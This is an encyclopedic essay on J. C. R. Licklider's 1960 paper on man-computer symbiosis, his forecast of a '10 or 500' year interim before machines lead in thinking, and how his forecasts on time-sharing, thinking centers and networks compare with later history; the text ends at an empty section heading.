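# Licklider's Forecast of Man-Computer Symbiosis and of the Interim Before Machines Lead in Thinking

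## Licklider's 1960 paper and the partnership it proposed

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used the term "man-computer symbiosis" for a close working partnership in which a person and a computer each contribute to the same line of thought as it develops. No such partnership existed when Licklider (1960) forecast one in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He expected it within a few years, and he expected the main intellectual advances of the following period to come from it. He conceded that machines alone would one day lead in thinking, and that the interim before then might last "10 or 500" years.

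The original printing of Licklider's paper is dated March 1960, and a note on its first page gives 13 January 1960 as the date the journal received the manuscript. Some reference pages wrongly date the paper to August 1962, possibly through confusion with a later paper of his on a similar subject. According to Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003), the 1960 paper was the first article in the first issue of a new engineering journal on human factors, the study of people as parts of technical systems.

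### Licklider and the computers of 1960

Licklider (1915–1990) studied hearing before he worked with computers. For his doctorate, which he received from the University of Rochester in 1942, he measured how animals' brains respond to tones. He spent the war at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory working out why speech over aircraft radio was so hard to follow, and in 1950 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). There he used analog computers, which represent quantities by voltages, to model how the brain processes sound. Fano's memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, traces his interest in digital computers to his frustration with how inflexible the analog ones were. He also led a group of psychologists at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's air-defence laboratory, which had digital computers with screens and light pens that one person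 could sit at and use.

In 1957 Licklider left for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a small acoustics consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which agreed to buy him a digital computer. He told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that the first one made mistakes and needed two and a half days to run a model that his analog machine had solved 30 times a second. The second, a PDP-1 delivered in 1959, had a screen and responded while he worked. He later told Rheingold (1985) that its effect on him was "a kind of religious conversion".

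Few people had that sort of access. Most large computers ran by batch processing. Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, describe how this worked at MIT's Computation Center in the early 1960s. Users submitted their programs and data on punched cards, which a small auxiliary machine copied onto magnetic tape. The main computer read one job at a time from the tape, ran it alone until it finished, and wrote the results to another tape, which the auxiliary machine printed. Users collected their printouts hours or days later.

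Batch processing kept an expensive computer busy, as intended, but did little to help people get programs working quickly. A new program usually had errors, so its author had to correct the cards and resubmit them, often several times. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* that each error took several hours to remove, if not a full day. A programmer could instead look for the error while sitting at the machine, but then the computer sat idle while the programmer thought.

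Licklider gave the example of a commander using a computer to direct a battle. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program, or translate it into machine instructions, and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The commander gets a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. By then the battle is over. A faster machine would hardly have helped, because the computer runs for less than six minutes in a week or more. Nearly all the delay comes from getting the question into the machine and the answer out.

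### What he meant by symbiosis

Licklider took the term "symbiosis" from biology and used a dictionary's definition of it as two dissimilar organisms living together in intimate association, or even close union. His example was the fig tree and the insect *Blastophaga*, which pollinates the tree and whose larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. The comparison is looser than it looks, since a computer gets nothing from its user that corresponds to the insect's food. But in both cases the partners are unlike and the result depends on both of them.

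Licklider distinguished man-computer symbiosis from two other ways of joining people to machines. One was "mechanically extended man," a phrase he borrowed from the engineering writer J. D. North, in which the machine extends the arm, as a crane does, or the eye, as a telescope does. The person does all the thinking, supplying the initiative, the direction, the integration of the parts and the criterion of success.

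In semi-automatic systems, by contrast, people are there "more to help than to be helped", as Licklider put it. The designers set out to automate the whole job, fell short, and kept people on for whatever the machine could not do. The system he knew best was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which computers combined radar reports into a picture of the air over North America and human operators helped to direct the defence. Kita found a 1958 report in which Licklider complained that SAGE was too much a matter of people aiding the machine. He did not oppose SAGE, though. He had helped with the studies behind it, and in 1957 he drafted a proposal called "The Truly SAGE System", in which scientists and engineers at consoles would share large computers to help them think.

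Licklider was using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" by the summer of 1958. Kita reads it as an argument against full automation, addressed to the Air Force, which was funding Licklider's work. That reading fits the 1958 report well. The 1960 paper is milder, because in it Licklider expects thinking to be automated eventually and argues mainly about what to do until then.

In Licklider's symbiosis, the person's next idea depends on what the computer has just done, and the computer's next step depends on the person's idea. This lies between the mechanically extended man, which is close to the case of someone who has already decided on a calculation and has the machine carry it out, and the semi-automatic system, where a person stays on only to handle what the program cannot.

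Licklider wanted two things from such a partnership. The first was help with formulative thinking, which means working out what the problem is rather than solving one already stated. The computers of 1960 could not give this help because their programs had to provide for every alternative in advance. When an unforeseen one came up, the computation stopped until someone extended the program. Licklider granted that this was sometimes no great disadvantage, and that a person who can think a problem through beforehand does not need symbiosis. But many problems are very hard to think through beforehand, and he thought people would solve these faster by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning or revealing unexpected consequences. He also believed there were problems that nobody could even formulate without a computer's help.

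His other aim was for people and computers to think together in real time, quickly enough to keep up with events, as one thinks with a colleague whose abilities supplement one's own. He called the two aims closely related. The connection is easy to see with batch processing, where each trial could take a day, making trial and error impractical.

### The self-study of 1957

All this assumed that computers could improve thinking if people had access to them. Licklider looked for evidence in a time-and-motion study of scientific work, like those industrial engineers made of factory work, but he could find no such study. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work.

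Licklider reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. Finding information took him much longer than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours instructing an assistant how to plot them, but he saw the relationships as soon as the graphs were ready. He once wanted to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He needed several hours of calculation to make the data comparable, and then a few seconds to compare them.

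Licklider told Aspray and Norberg another story of this kind. A student, Jerry Elkind, had experimental data that filled about a hundred sheets of graph paper, and neither he nor Licklider could make out the pattern. They marked each point with a heavy blob and laid the sheets out on the floor of an MIT building, and the pattern was obvious when they looked down from a mezzanine.

Licklider's examples are concrete enough to believe, but a sample of one can show only that such a working life exists, not that it is common. He himself called the sampling inadequate, and said he hoped his case was not typical but feared it was. He was also observing himself, published no breakdown of the hours, and kept fewer records than he had planned because the record-keeping took up so much time. He may also have been looking for what he found. In Rheingold's account, the self-study came first and the idea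 of a thinking partner grew out of it, but Kita dates the "Truly SAGE" draft, which described shared computers for scientists, to the same summer.

The claim has also become stronger in the retelling. Fano describes the analysis as detailed and lengthy, and assigns all of the 85 per cent to routine clerical or mechanical operations. Licklider said that 85 per cent of his time went on getting into a position to think, and said separately that his time went "mainly" on work that was essentially clerical or mechanical. Learning something one needs to know is part of getting into a position to think, but it is not obviously clerical or mechanical.

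If the number is nevertheless right, and a machine could do all of the preparation instantly, the work would take 15 per cent as long as before, and a scientist would finish it between six and seven times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). That is an upper limit, and it assumes that preparation and thought can be fully separated. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that one often knew how the work would come out before finishing it, which suggests that some of the thinking happened during the plotting.

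Licklider also wrote that his choices of what to attempt had depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible, rather than on whether he was intellectually capable of the task. This is probably more important than the findings he quantified. If it holds for other scientists too, a machine that took over the clerical work would change which questions they ask, and counting the hours saved would not measure that effect.

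### Who would do what

Licklider based his division of labour between people and computers on their different abilities. He described people as noisy and slow, but able to do many things in parallel and to change course when they learn something new. Computers were very fast and very accurate, but they could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and had to follow their programs rigidly. He admitted that such generalisations were hazardous because computers' abilities were increasing almost daily, but he thought the differences were large enough to justify assigning different work to each.

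| Function | Assigned to | Licklider's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and supplying motivation | People | "at least in the early years" |
| Forming hypotheses, asking questions, thinking of mechanisms and models | People | Approximate and fallible contributions, but leading ones |
| Recalling that someone once did relevant work | People | A rough idea of the date and the journal is enough |
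| Defining criteria, evaluating results, guiding the line of thought | People | Includes judging the computer's contributions |
| Handling very improbable situations | People | Already one of the operator's main functions in 1960 |
| Filling gaps where the program has no routine | People | None |
| Turning hypotheses into testable models and testing them against data | Computers | People point roughly to the data and approve the selection |
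| Simulating models and displaying the results | Computers | People examine the behaviour |
| Retrieving information, calculating, transforming data, plotting graphs | Computers | In several alternative ways if the person is unsure what to ask for |
| Evaluating proposed courses of action by statistics, decision theory or game theory | Computers | Elementary evaluations, where there is a basis for formal analysis |
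| Diagnosis, pattern-matching, recognising what is relevant | Mainly people | Computers do what they profitably can, with "clearly secondary status" |

In the 1988 interview he stated the principle more briefly, saying that people would do the heuristic part of the work, which relies on judgement and rules of thumb, and computers would do the algorithmic part, which one can see exactly how to program.

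Licklider left rare situations to the person because their probabilities add up. If a thousand independent kinds of mishap each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of occurring on a given day, the chance that at least one occurs is close to one in ten. A designer cannot write a routine for every kind, so a person, who can improvise, handles them.

This part of the scheme is hard to reconcile with his criticism of semi-automatic systems, where people also handle whatever the program cannot. The difference must lie in the other rows of the table. In a symbiosis, the person also sets the goals, supplies the hypotheses and judges the results. Without those functions, the person would only be helping a machine, which is what Licklider objected to in SAGE.

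Licklider expected that in many operations the contributions of the person and the computer would blend so completely that they would be hard to separate in analysis. For example, both might come up with relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer might then suggest the course of action that the person already favoured on intuition. He offered the division of labour only for operations where the contributions stay to some extent distinct.

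Licklider put a time limit on only one part of the list, saying that people would set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years." He was probably describing the start of the partnership, based on the abilities of the machines he knew. Given what he conceded to machines elsewhere in the paper, he is unlikely to have thought that people would keep forming hypotheses and evaluating for longer than they set goals.

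### Five prerequisites

The equipment that the scheme took for granted was not available, Licklider wrote, and nobody had written the programs. He named five obstacles.

1. **Speed and cost.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think, so it would have to divide its time among many users, who might reach it through a network of "thinking centers".
2. **Memory hardware.** Holding any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars, so he proposed to store only the quantitative parts and the references and to leave the rest in books.
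3. **Memory organization.** The computer would have to find an item by its name or by its pattern, and much faster than by searching through the memory from one end to the other.
4. **Language.** People instruct each other by stating goals, whereas programs spelled out every step, and he thought this mismatch might be the most serious obstacle of all.
5. **Input and output.** Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he wanted a surface on which person and machine could both write and draw, large wall displays for teams and, for some users, speech.

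In October 1962 Licklider became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). By Fano's account, the programme Licklider launched there was the one he had outlined in his 1960 paper.

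## What the passage about the interim predicts

When Licklider began the ARPA programme, he did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He had written in the introduction to his 1960 paper that symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technical systems. His whole forecast of the interim is in a single paragraph there, part of which describes what would come after symbiosis.

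### Four claims

The paragraph makes four separate claims.

1. Machines will in time outdo the human brain in most of its functions.
2. A "fairly long interim" will come first.
3. During the interim, people and computers working together will make the main intellectual advances.
4. The length of the interim is very uncertain. It might be 15 years, but "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

Licklider was more confident of some of the four predictions than of others. He called the first "entirely possible" before conceding it, but used "will" for the second and third. He seems to have been surer of the partnership than of what would follow it. His statement that the years of partnership should be the most creative and exciting in human history is more a hope than a forecast.

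He based the first claim on programs that already existed. One, by Herbert Gelernter at IBM, proved theorems in plane geometry at about the speed of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. Others rivalled people in restricted areas, and he thought that a more general program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw might remove some of the restrictions. The claim covers most of the brain functions that people in 1960 considered exclusively human. A machine that performs one of those functions therefore counts towards the claim, even if people have since stopped regarding the task as a sign of intelligence.

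Licklider conceded "dominance" in "cerebration", or thinking, to machines. The paragraph is about who does the best thinking, though "dominance" may now suggest machines ruling over people. Nothing in the paper describes machines governing anyone. The closest he came was to leave open who would set the goals after the early years.

### Whether he meant the concession

Licklider wrote that it seemed worthwhile to "avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by granting machines the distant future. Taken alone, this concession could be a tactical move to claim the near future for his own project. Kita describes a draft report to the Air Force's scientific advisers, dated April 1961, when artificial intelligence, bionics (engineering modelled on living things) and symbiosis were competing for support. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three,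 but he recommended money for artificial intelligence as well.

*AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) is a history of how research on AI and on human-computer interaction drifted apart. It calls Licklider a psychologist "who was not convinced by the vision" of AI, although his funding helped to establish the field. Grudin quotes the sentences about the 15 years but not the concession just before them, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Licklider writes "(other) enthusiasts" there, so he appears to count himself as one.

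Kita instead reads "(other)" as meaning enthusiasts other than the researchers Licklider had just cited. The grammar allows this, and on this reading Licklider says nothing about himself. But those researchers included Newell, Simon and Oliver Selfridge, who were among the field's leaders, and a writer hoping to avoid an argument would be unlikely to leave them out. It is simpler to read the brackets as a small joke in which Licklider counts himself among the enthusiasts.

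His other statements fit that reading. In "The Truly SAGE System", his 1957 draft, he saw little reason to confine either the person or the machine to what at first looked like its own zone, and he thought the two would be easier to couple if the machine were partly "in man's image". In 1988, when he no longer had rivals to placate, he told Aspray and Norberg that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, had seen interactive computing mainly as a convenience for writing AI programs. He said he himself had expected an interval before "machines taking over", which looked "considerable" though he did not know how long it would be. He was recalling this 28 years later and may have made his earlier view neater than it was, but his account matches the 1960 paragraph, in which a long period of joint work comes first and machines lead in the end.

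Grudin's description is fair if the vision includes when it was expected to come true. He is referring to forecasts such as Simon's in 1960, that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Licklider was more cautious about dates. An encyclopedia biography, *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, describes him as sceptical that full automation of systems involving human decisions would come early. But neither the paper nor the interview shows him doubting that machines would eventually become that capable.

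### How later writers cite the passage

Some recent papers describe the partnership Licklider forecast but omit his expectation that it would end with machines in the lead. Tong (2026), for example, in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on human-AI collaboration, presents his vision as one "not of automation, but of deep, co-equal partnership." "Co-equal" is doubtful even for the partnership itself, since Licklider reserved the leading contributions for people. The two would be equal only briefly, if at all, as the lead passed from people to machines.

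Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, traces present-day work on human-AI co-creation back to Licklider. In Davis's account, Licklider suggested that future intelligent systems would emerge through partnership "rather than autonomous machine intelligence alone". The 1960 paper forecasts both, with partnership first and autonomous machine intelligence later.

Muehlhauser (2016) made the same omission earlier, in a review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He quoted the "10 or 500" passage at length but replaced the concession with an ellipsis. He wanted to show that some forecasts of the period were more conservative than the famous ones, and the passage does support that with respect to dates. Kita quotes the concession in full, and a handful of citations is too few to establish how common the omission is.

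A machine that does better without a person is evidence against Licklider if he meant symbiosis as a permanent alternative to autonomous AI. If he meant it as an interim, he expected such a machine, and the remaining question is whether it came earlier or later than he predicted.

### The study group and the year 1980

The figure of 15 years is based on an estimate that Licklider attributed to "a multidisciplinary study group" examining the Air Force's future research problems. The group estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980.

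Licklider did not name the group, but it was very probably the special study that the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command carried out in 1958. Kita found the text of an oral report that Licklider gave in November of that year for the study's Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. The text was among Licklider's papers. In it he estimated that machines would need 10 to 20 years to reach this point, which he described in almost the same words as in 1960. According to *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, the Air Force's summer studies of 1957 and 1958 met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Grudin dates the study to 1960, which can hardly be right, because Licklider had submitted his manuscript by the middle of that January.

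If this identification is correct, the estimate was not independent of Licklider. He was the committee's spokesman, and the estimate was useful to his argument. His 1958 report opened with a joke about a president who presses a golden button and a computer that is glad to be asked the question. He then argued that this kind of automation was not close, so people would remain part of Air Force systems and research on communication between people and machines was worth funding. A very early date for thinking machines would have weakened this case. Ten to twenty years from 1958 gives 1968 to 1978, so the paper's date of 1980 is roughly the late end of the range he had given the Air Force.

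The estimate also describes something short of dominance. A machine might do much thinking of military significance on its own while people working with machines still made the main advances elsewhere. Licklider had just placed the dominance of machines in the "distant future", yet he treated 1980 as the end of the interim. Unless he considered twenty years distant, his calculation puts the end of the interim earlier than his description does.

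### The arithmetic

Of the 20 years from 1960 to 1980, Licklider allowed "say, five years" to develop symbiosis, which left 15 years to use it, from 1965 to 1980. He apparently considered 15 years enough to call the interim "fairly long". The interim would end in 1975 if the 15 years became 10, and in 2465 if they became 500.

He wrote "10 or 500", not "10 to 500", and attached no probabilities, so the numbers are best read as a warning not to trust the 15 rather than as the calculated limits of a range. His alternatives were 5 years shorter and 485 years longer than the 15, so he seems to have worried much more that the study group's date was too early than too late.

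Grudin calls Licklider's range "breathtaking uncertainty", and some of Licklider's contemporaries were far more definite. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is between 13 and 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. But Licklider's range looks less unusual when compared with later forecasts by AI researchers. In 1977 McCarthy expected the necessary breakthroughs to take "five to 500 years". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

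The 15-year interim is also a remainder, because Licklider took the time until machines could think alone and subtracted the time he allowed for building the partnership. If the partnership takes longer to build, the interim gets shorter, unless artificial intelligence is late as well. If symbiosis had taken 20 years to develop and the study group had been right about 1980, there would have been no interim.

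There are two ways to apply "10 or 500" today. One is to keep Licklider's calendar, in which the interim ends between 1975 and 2465 regardless of when the partnership began. The other is to count the years from when symbiosis actually arrived, which makes the result depend heavily on that date.

| Start of the interim | Years run by 2026 | End if it lasts 10 years | End if it lasts 15 years | End if it lasts 500 years |
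|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1965, with interactive computing | 61 | 1975 | 1980 | 2465 |
| Late 2022, with conversational AI | 4 | 2032 | 2037 | 2522 |

### When the partnership began

The first argument for 1965 is that Licklider himself projected that date. By then, as Kita notes, most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly among them. A person at a terminal could run a program, look at the result and decide on the next step while the problem was still fresh, which is the guided trial and error Licklider wanted. Most of the work he assigned to computers requires a fast interactive machine, but it doesn't require intelligence.

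In 1965, computers still did only what their programs provided for, and their users still had to spell out the steps. Licklider's standard was that people would think with a computer as they did with a colleague, and few would have said they did so with a time-sharing terminal.

That standard points to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first conversational AI to come into wide use. Its users could state a goal in ordinary language, object to the answer and change the question as they went. ChatGPT could respond to a turn that no programmer had foreseen, whereas such a turn stopped a program in 1960. It could also help someone who did not yet know what to ask, and such help with formulative thinking was the first of Licklider's two aims.

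But a system like this also proposes hypotheses, which Licklider reserved for people, so machines start taking over some of the human work at about the time the partnership begins. An interim that started in 2022 could therefore be very short. A 2022 start also implies that decades of interactive design, simulation and data analysis were not symbiosis, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that five years of development would be enough.

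The earlier date, 1965, fits the tasks he listed, and the later one, late 2022, fits the kind of exchange he hoped for. The partnership plausibly arrived gradually between them. The choice of starting date greatly affects how the interim compares with his estimates. Counted from 1965, the interim, if it is still going on, has lasted four times his initial figure of 15 years but only about 12 per cent of the 500. Counted from late 2022, it has not yet reached half of his lowest figure.

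### How one could tell that the interim had ended

Licklider did not say how anyone would recognise the end. His paper suggests three possible marks of it:

- adding a person no longer improves on the machine
- the main intellectual advances come from machines alone
- machines take over the functions that he reserved for people

Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider at ARPA, came close to stating the first of these in a 1965 talk that Kita quotes. There was much discussion then of a laboratory where mathematicians would prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland said the laboratory would be "useless" if a machine could prove new theorems by itself.

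The interim can continue after a machine is able to prove theorems by itself, because a mathematician who uses the machine may still prove more theorems, or more interesting ones. The test is to compare the machine alone with the same machine and a person on the same task. If the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, there is synergy, and the person is still contributing something. The interim is over for that task when synergy disappears for good.

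Augmentation, unlike synergy, means only that a person does better with AI than alone. It can continue long after synergy has ended. A weak chess player who copies a strong program's moves will play far better than before but add nothing to the program's play. Evidence that AI helps people therefore doesn't show that the interim continues.

The second mark, advances from machines alone, is the closest to Licklider's own wording, because he defined the interim by who makes the main advances. Applying it requires definitions of "alone" and "main". If "alone" ruled out help from the people who built the machine, no machine would qualify. A workable meaning is that no person contributed to the thinking after the problem was posed. Even this may be too generous to the machine, since Licklider regarded formulating the problem as a large part of the thinking, and people would have done that part.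 "Main" presumably means most of the important advances, in which case a single discovery by a machine would not end the interim.

The third mark can be checked against Licklider's division of labour by looking at who actually does the work he gave to people, such as setting goals and evaluating results. That work may not go to whoever would do it best. As Muehlhauser points out, Simon expected in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but that people would keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest. Conversely, people may leave the evaluation of results to a machine that is worse at it than they are, because it is cheaper or because they are busy.

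The three marks therefore need not appear together, in a fixed order, or in every field at once. Licklider wrote about thinking as a whole, but a human partner may stop adding anything in a game with fixed rules long before this happens in medicine or physics.

### What could prove the forecast wrong

On Licklider's calendar, the interim would have been shorter than he forecast only if machines had come to lead in thinking before 1975. They did not, so nothing that happens before 2465 can now contradict his forecast of its length. Counting the interim from late 2022 instead makes the forecast easier to refute, because an interim that ended before late 2032 would be shorter than his lowest figure of ten years.

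Good took a greater risk by giving specific dates, and had to keep revising them. Muehlhauser records that in 1962 Good guessed that machines would become able to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and by 1970 had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Licklider never needed to revise his range of "10 or 500" years, but it was too wide to be of much use to anyone making plans.

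His other three claims are more informative. He set no deadline for his claim that machines will outdo the brain, so no one can refute it, but one can confirm it one function at a time. His claim that an interim comes first would have been false if machines had taken the lead before any real partnership existed.

The claim that could most easily be proved wrong is that people and computers together make the main advances during the interim. It would be false if those advances came mostly from people working without computers, or from people who used computers only for calculations they had already decided on. The claim is hard to reconcile with an interim that starts in 1965, because mathematicians and theoretical physicists did much of their best work in the following decade with paper and chalk. Either the partnership existed for years before it produced the main advances, or it began later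 than Licklider projected.

Licklider's forecasts about equipment are easier to test because several include dates. For example, he envisioned "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years and reported an estimate that practical speech recognition was perhaps five years away.

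## Interactive computing and networks: the forecasts against the record

Four of Licklider's 1960 forecasts about equipment concerned how people would get access to computers and to each other's work: time-sharing, a "thinking center", a network of such centers, and a surface on which a person and a computer could both draw and write. He returned to these ideas in a 1963 memorandum, a 1965 book and a 1968 article, sometimes with new dates. From 1962 to 1964 he directed the ARPA office that paid for some of the equipment, so a forecast that came true is not always evidence of foresight.

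### Time-sharing

Time-sharing was the safest of the four forecasts, because Licklider reported in 1960 that such systems were already "under active development". He had got the idea from the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey at a conference in Paris in 1959, the same year that McCarthy proposed a time-sharing system to MIT. In a note in the SAILDART archive (1983), McCarthy recalled explaining his ideas around 1960 to Licklider and Ed Fredkin at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), where McCarthy was a consultant.

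Time-sharing was necessary because computers were so expensive. Walden and Van Vleck put the price of an IBM 7094, one of the fastest computers of the mid-1960s, at about $3.5 million, and few institutions could afford to leave such a machine idle while one person read, typed or thought.

A time-sharing system fills those pauses with other people's work. A supervisory program stays in the computer's memory and collects what everyone types. When a user gives a command, the supervisor loads that user's program into the rest of the memory and runs it until a clock interrupts it a short time later. If the program has not finished, the supervisor copies it in its current state to a magnetic drum or disk and loads the next user's program. On its next turn, the first program continues from where it stopped. If the turns come quickly enough, each user seems to have the whole computer.

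Fernando Corbató and two programmers at MIT, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley, began designing a time-sharing system in the spring of 1961 and had it working by November. Their Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) had four typewriter terminals and swapped programs on magnetic tape, because the machine had no disk. It was called "compatible" because ordinary batch jobs could still run on the same computer. BBN followed in September 1962 with a system on its much smaller PDP-1. The Computer History Museum credits that system to Fredkin and Jack Dennis of MIT, though McCarthy remembered taking technical charge of it after Fredkin left. Dartmouth College had its own system by May 1964, according to the chronology in *Multics* (2003).

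All these projects began without money from Licklider's office, which he joined only in October 1962. ARPA paid for work on a larger scale. Licklider wanted a big laboratory at MIT, which became Project MAC, and ARPA bought it a second computer to run CTSS. The first was not always available, because IBM had supplied it on generous terms and kept one of the three daily shifts for itself. Walden and Van Vleck report that the operators also had to stop whatever was running if IBM's president needed a handicap calculated for a yacht race.

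Project MAC's system went into service in November 1963. Fano, the project's first director, described it in *The MAC System* (1964). The system had 108 typewriter terminals, mostly on the MIT campus, of which 24 could be in use at once. The paper includes the complete record of a 63-minute demonstration session from June 1964, in which Fano wrote a program to find prime numbers. It failed to compile because he had left out a word. He corrected the line and compiled the program successfully seven minutes later, which would have taken hours under batch processing.

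Fano's 63 minutes at the terminal used 1.3 minutes of computer time, or about 2 per cent. At that rate the machine could have served nearly 50 people like him, if they never needed it at the same moment. In practice it was crowded with half as many. All the lines assigned to his group were busy when he logged in, so the system gave him a standby line, from which it could disconnect him.

By 1968 the systems at MIT, the University of California at Berkeley and the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica had together been serving about a thousand people for several years. That figure comes from *The Computer as a Communication Device*, by Licklider and Robert Taylor, who by then ran Licklider's old office at ARPA. Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprints the article with the 1960 paper. A large system could typically support 20 to 30 users at a time. This was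 a success for the forecast, but the group of users was small and included many leading computer researchers.

People also shared processors because computers were expensive. Licklider and Taylor noted that processing costs had been halving at least every two years. If that continued for 20 years, the capacity of a $3.5 million machine would cost about $3,400, roughly the price of a personal computer in the early 1980s. Licklider said in 1988 that sharing the processor had never been fundamentally important. He had wanted people to share memory and its contents, and that need remained after processors became cheap.

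### The thinking center

Licklider's forecast of a "thinking center" has the clearest date. In 1960 he thought it reasonable to envision one "10 or 15 years hence", between 1970 and 1975. It would combine the functions of a library with better ways to store and find information and the help in thinking that he wanted from symbiosis.

By 1964, Project MAC had some of what Licklider forecast. Its users could store their own files, borrow public programs and, if they worked on the same design, check each other's progress, but it was not a library. Lesk recounts in *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval* that computer retrieval struggled for adoption in the 1970s and that free-text search became routine only in the 1980s and 1990s. He expected fast access to the contents of the world's libraries by about 2010, about 35 years after the later date in Licklider's forecast.

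In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), based on a study he had led at BBN, Licklider looked further ahead, to the year 2000. The book described "procognitive systems", through which people at consoles would work with the body of knowledge itself instead of fetching documents. It repeated a maxim that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. His own forecast of a thinking center did not fit the maxim, because he had overestimated what 15 years would bring.

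By 2000 people could search the World Wide Web from home, so the book's forecast of access was more accurate than the 1960 paper's. But the web still held only part of what a large library did, and search engines found pages, leaving readers to work out the answers themselves. The functions that Licklider had combined in a single center ended up spread among many companies and institutions.

### A network that began partly as a joke

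In 1960 Licklider extended his idea of a thinking center to a network in a single sentence. He wrote that the picture "readily enlarges itself" into a set of centers connected to one another by wide-band lines and to individual users by leased wires. He gave no separate date for the network.

In April 1963, Licklider had to postpone a meeting of the researchers his office supported. In *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider, 1963), he described how a network might help him with his own research. He imagined himself at SDC, trying to fit curves to data from a hearing experiment without a good program for plotting them. He searches his own computer, then the other centers, and finds a program on a disk in Berkeley, written in a different programming language. The network links it to his own programs. Eventually, he thought, the network should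 also decide whether to send his data to a distant program or bring the program to the data.

The memo discusses the difficulties more than the promise. Each center had its own machines and conventions, so the centers would need at least an agreed way to ask one another which language they used. Licklider compared this to the science-fiction problem of how unrelated intelligent beings could start a conversation. He also left open whether most of the computers would ever work together except on rare occasions.

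Despite the memo's title, the network Licklider described had at least four large computers and perhaps six or eight small ones, and he set no date for it. An encyclopedia article, *MIT and the Galactic Network*, credits him with predicting that millions of people would use a "Galactic Network" by 2000, when the internet actually had hundreds of millions of users. The prediction cannot come from this memo, which gives no number of users. The user in the memo's example borrows programs and leaves some of his own for others, but never writes to another person.

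In a second interview from 1988, *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016), Licklider played down the idea of the network. He said that he and his colleagues had talked about it "in a semi-humorous way" and had chosen a deliberately grandiose name because they did not expect to get to it soon. Making the time-sharing systems work took all their effort. His main point was that the talk of 1962 to 1964 was not serious in the way that the talk of 1967 to 1969 was.

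He may have been too modest, since the memo works through the technical problems carefully. His memory for dates was also unreliable. In the same interview he said he had studied his own working hours after the PDP-1 arrived, but in 1960 he had dated that study to 1957. Still, there is no reason to doubt his main point, because his office did not build a network while he ran it.

### Baran, Taylor and Roberts

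The people who built the network had sources besides Licklider. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a communications network could survive an attack. His design cut messages into small blocks and passed each from point to point by whatever route was open. This method, now called packet switching, is the basis of the internet. Baran published a paper on it in 1964, as well as eleven volumes of reports.

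Licklider knew this work, probably through an Air Force study group, and had read much of it. He told Pelkey that he realised only very late that the others at ARPA had not. He recalled that they found out around 1967 or 1968, when their own plans were well advanced. If he is right, the person best placed to pass on the most important technical idea about networks did not do so, and may not have thought it urgent.

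Licklider's effect on Larry Roberts, an engineer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is easier to document. In November 1964, four months after Licklider left ARPA for IBM, both men went to a conference in Hot Springs, Virginia. *Networking*, from History of Computer Communications, quotes Roberts as saying that he had no strong direction before the trip, that Licklider was arguing for the "Intergalactic Network", and that he concluded he should work on communication between computers. Licklider could not confirm this when Pelkey asked him. He remembered giving a talk and being very enthusiastic, and said he used the trip partly to recruit.

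Sutherland, who took over at ARPA in 1964, concentrated on graphics. Taylor, his successor, made the network a project. In Licklider's words, Taylor "got excited about the network idea, and it ceased to be funny". Roberts had taken part in an experiment that linked a computer at Lincoln Laboratory to one at SDC, on the other side of the country. He joined Taylor's office to run the project. Licklider thought Roberts wanted at least a dozen sites and probably a hundred, because a small experiment would not show whether the network was useful.

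### What the 1968 article predicted

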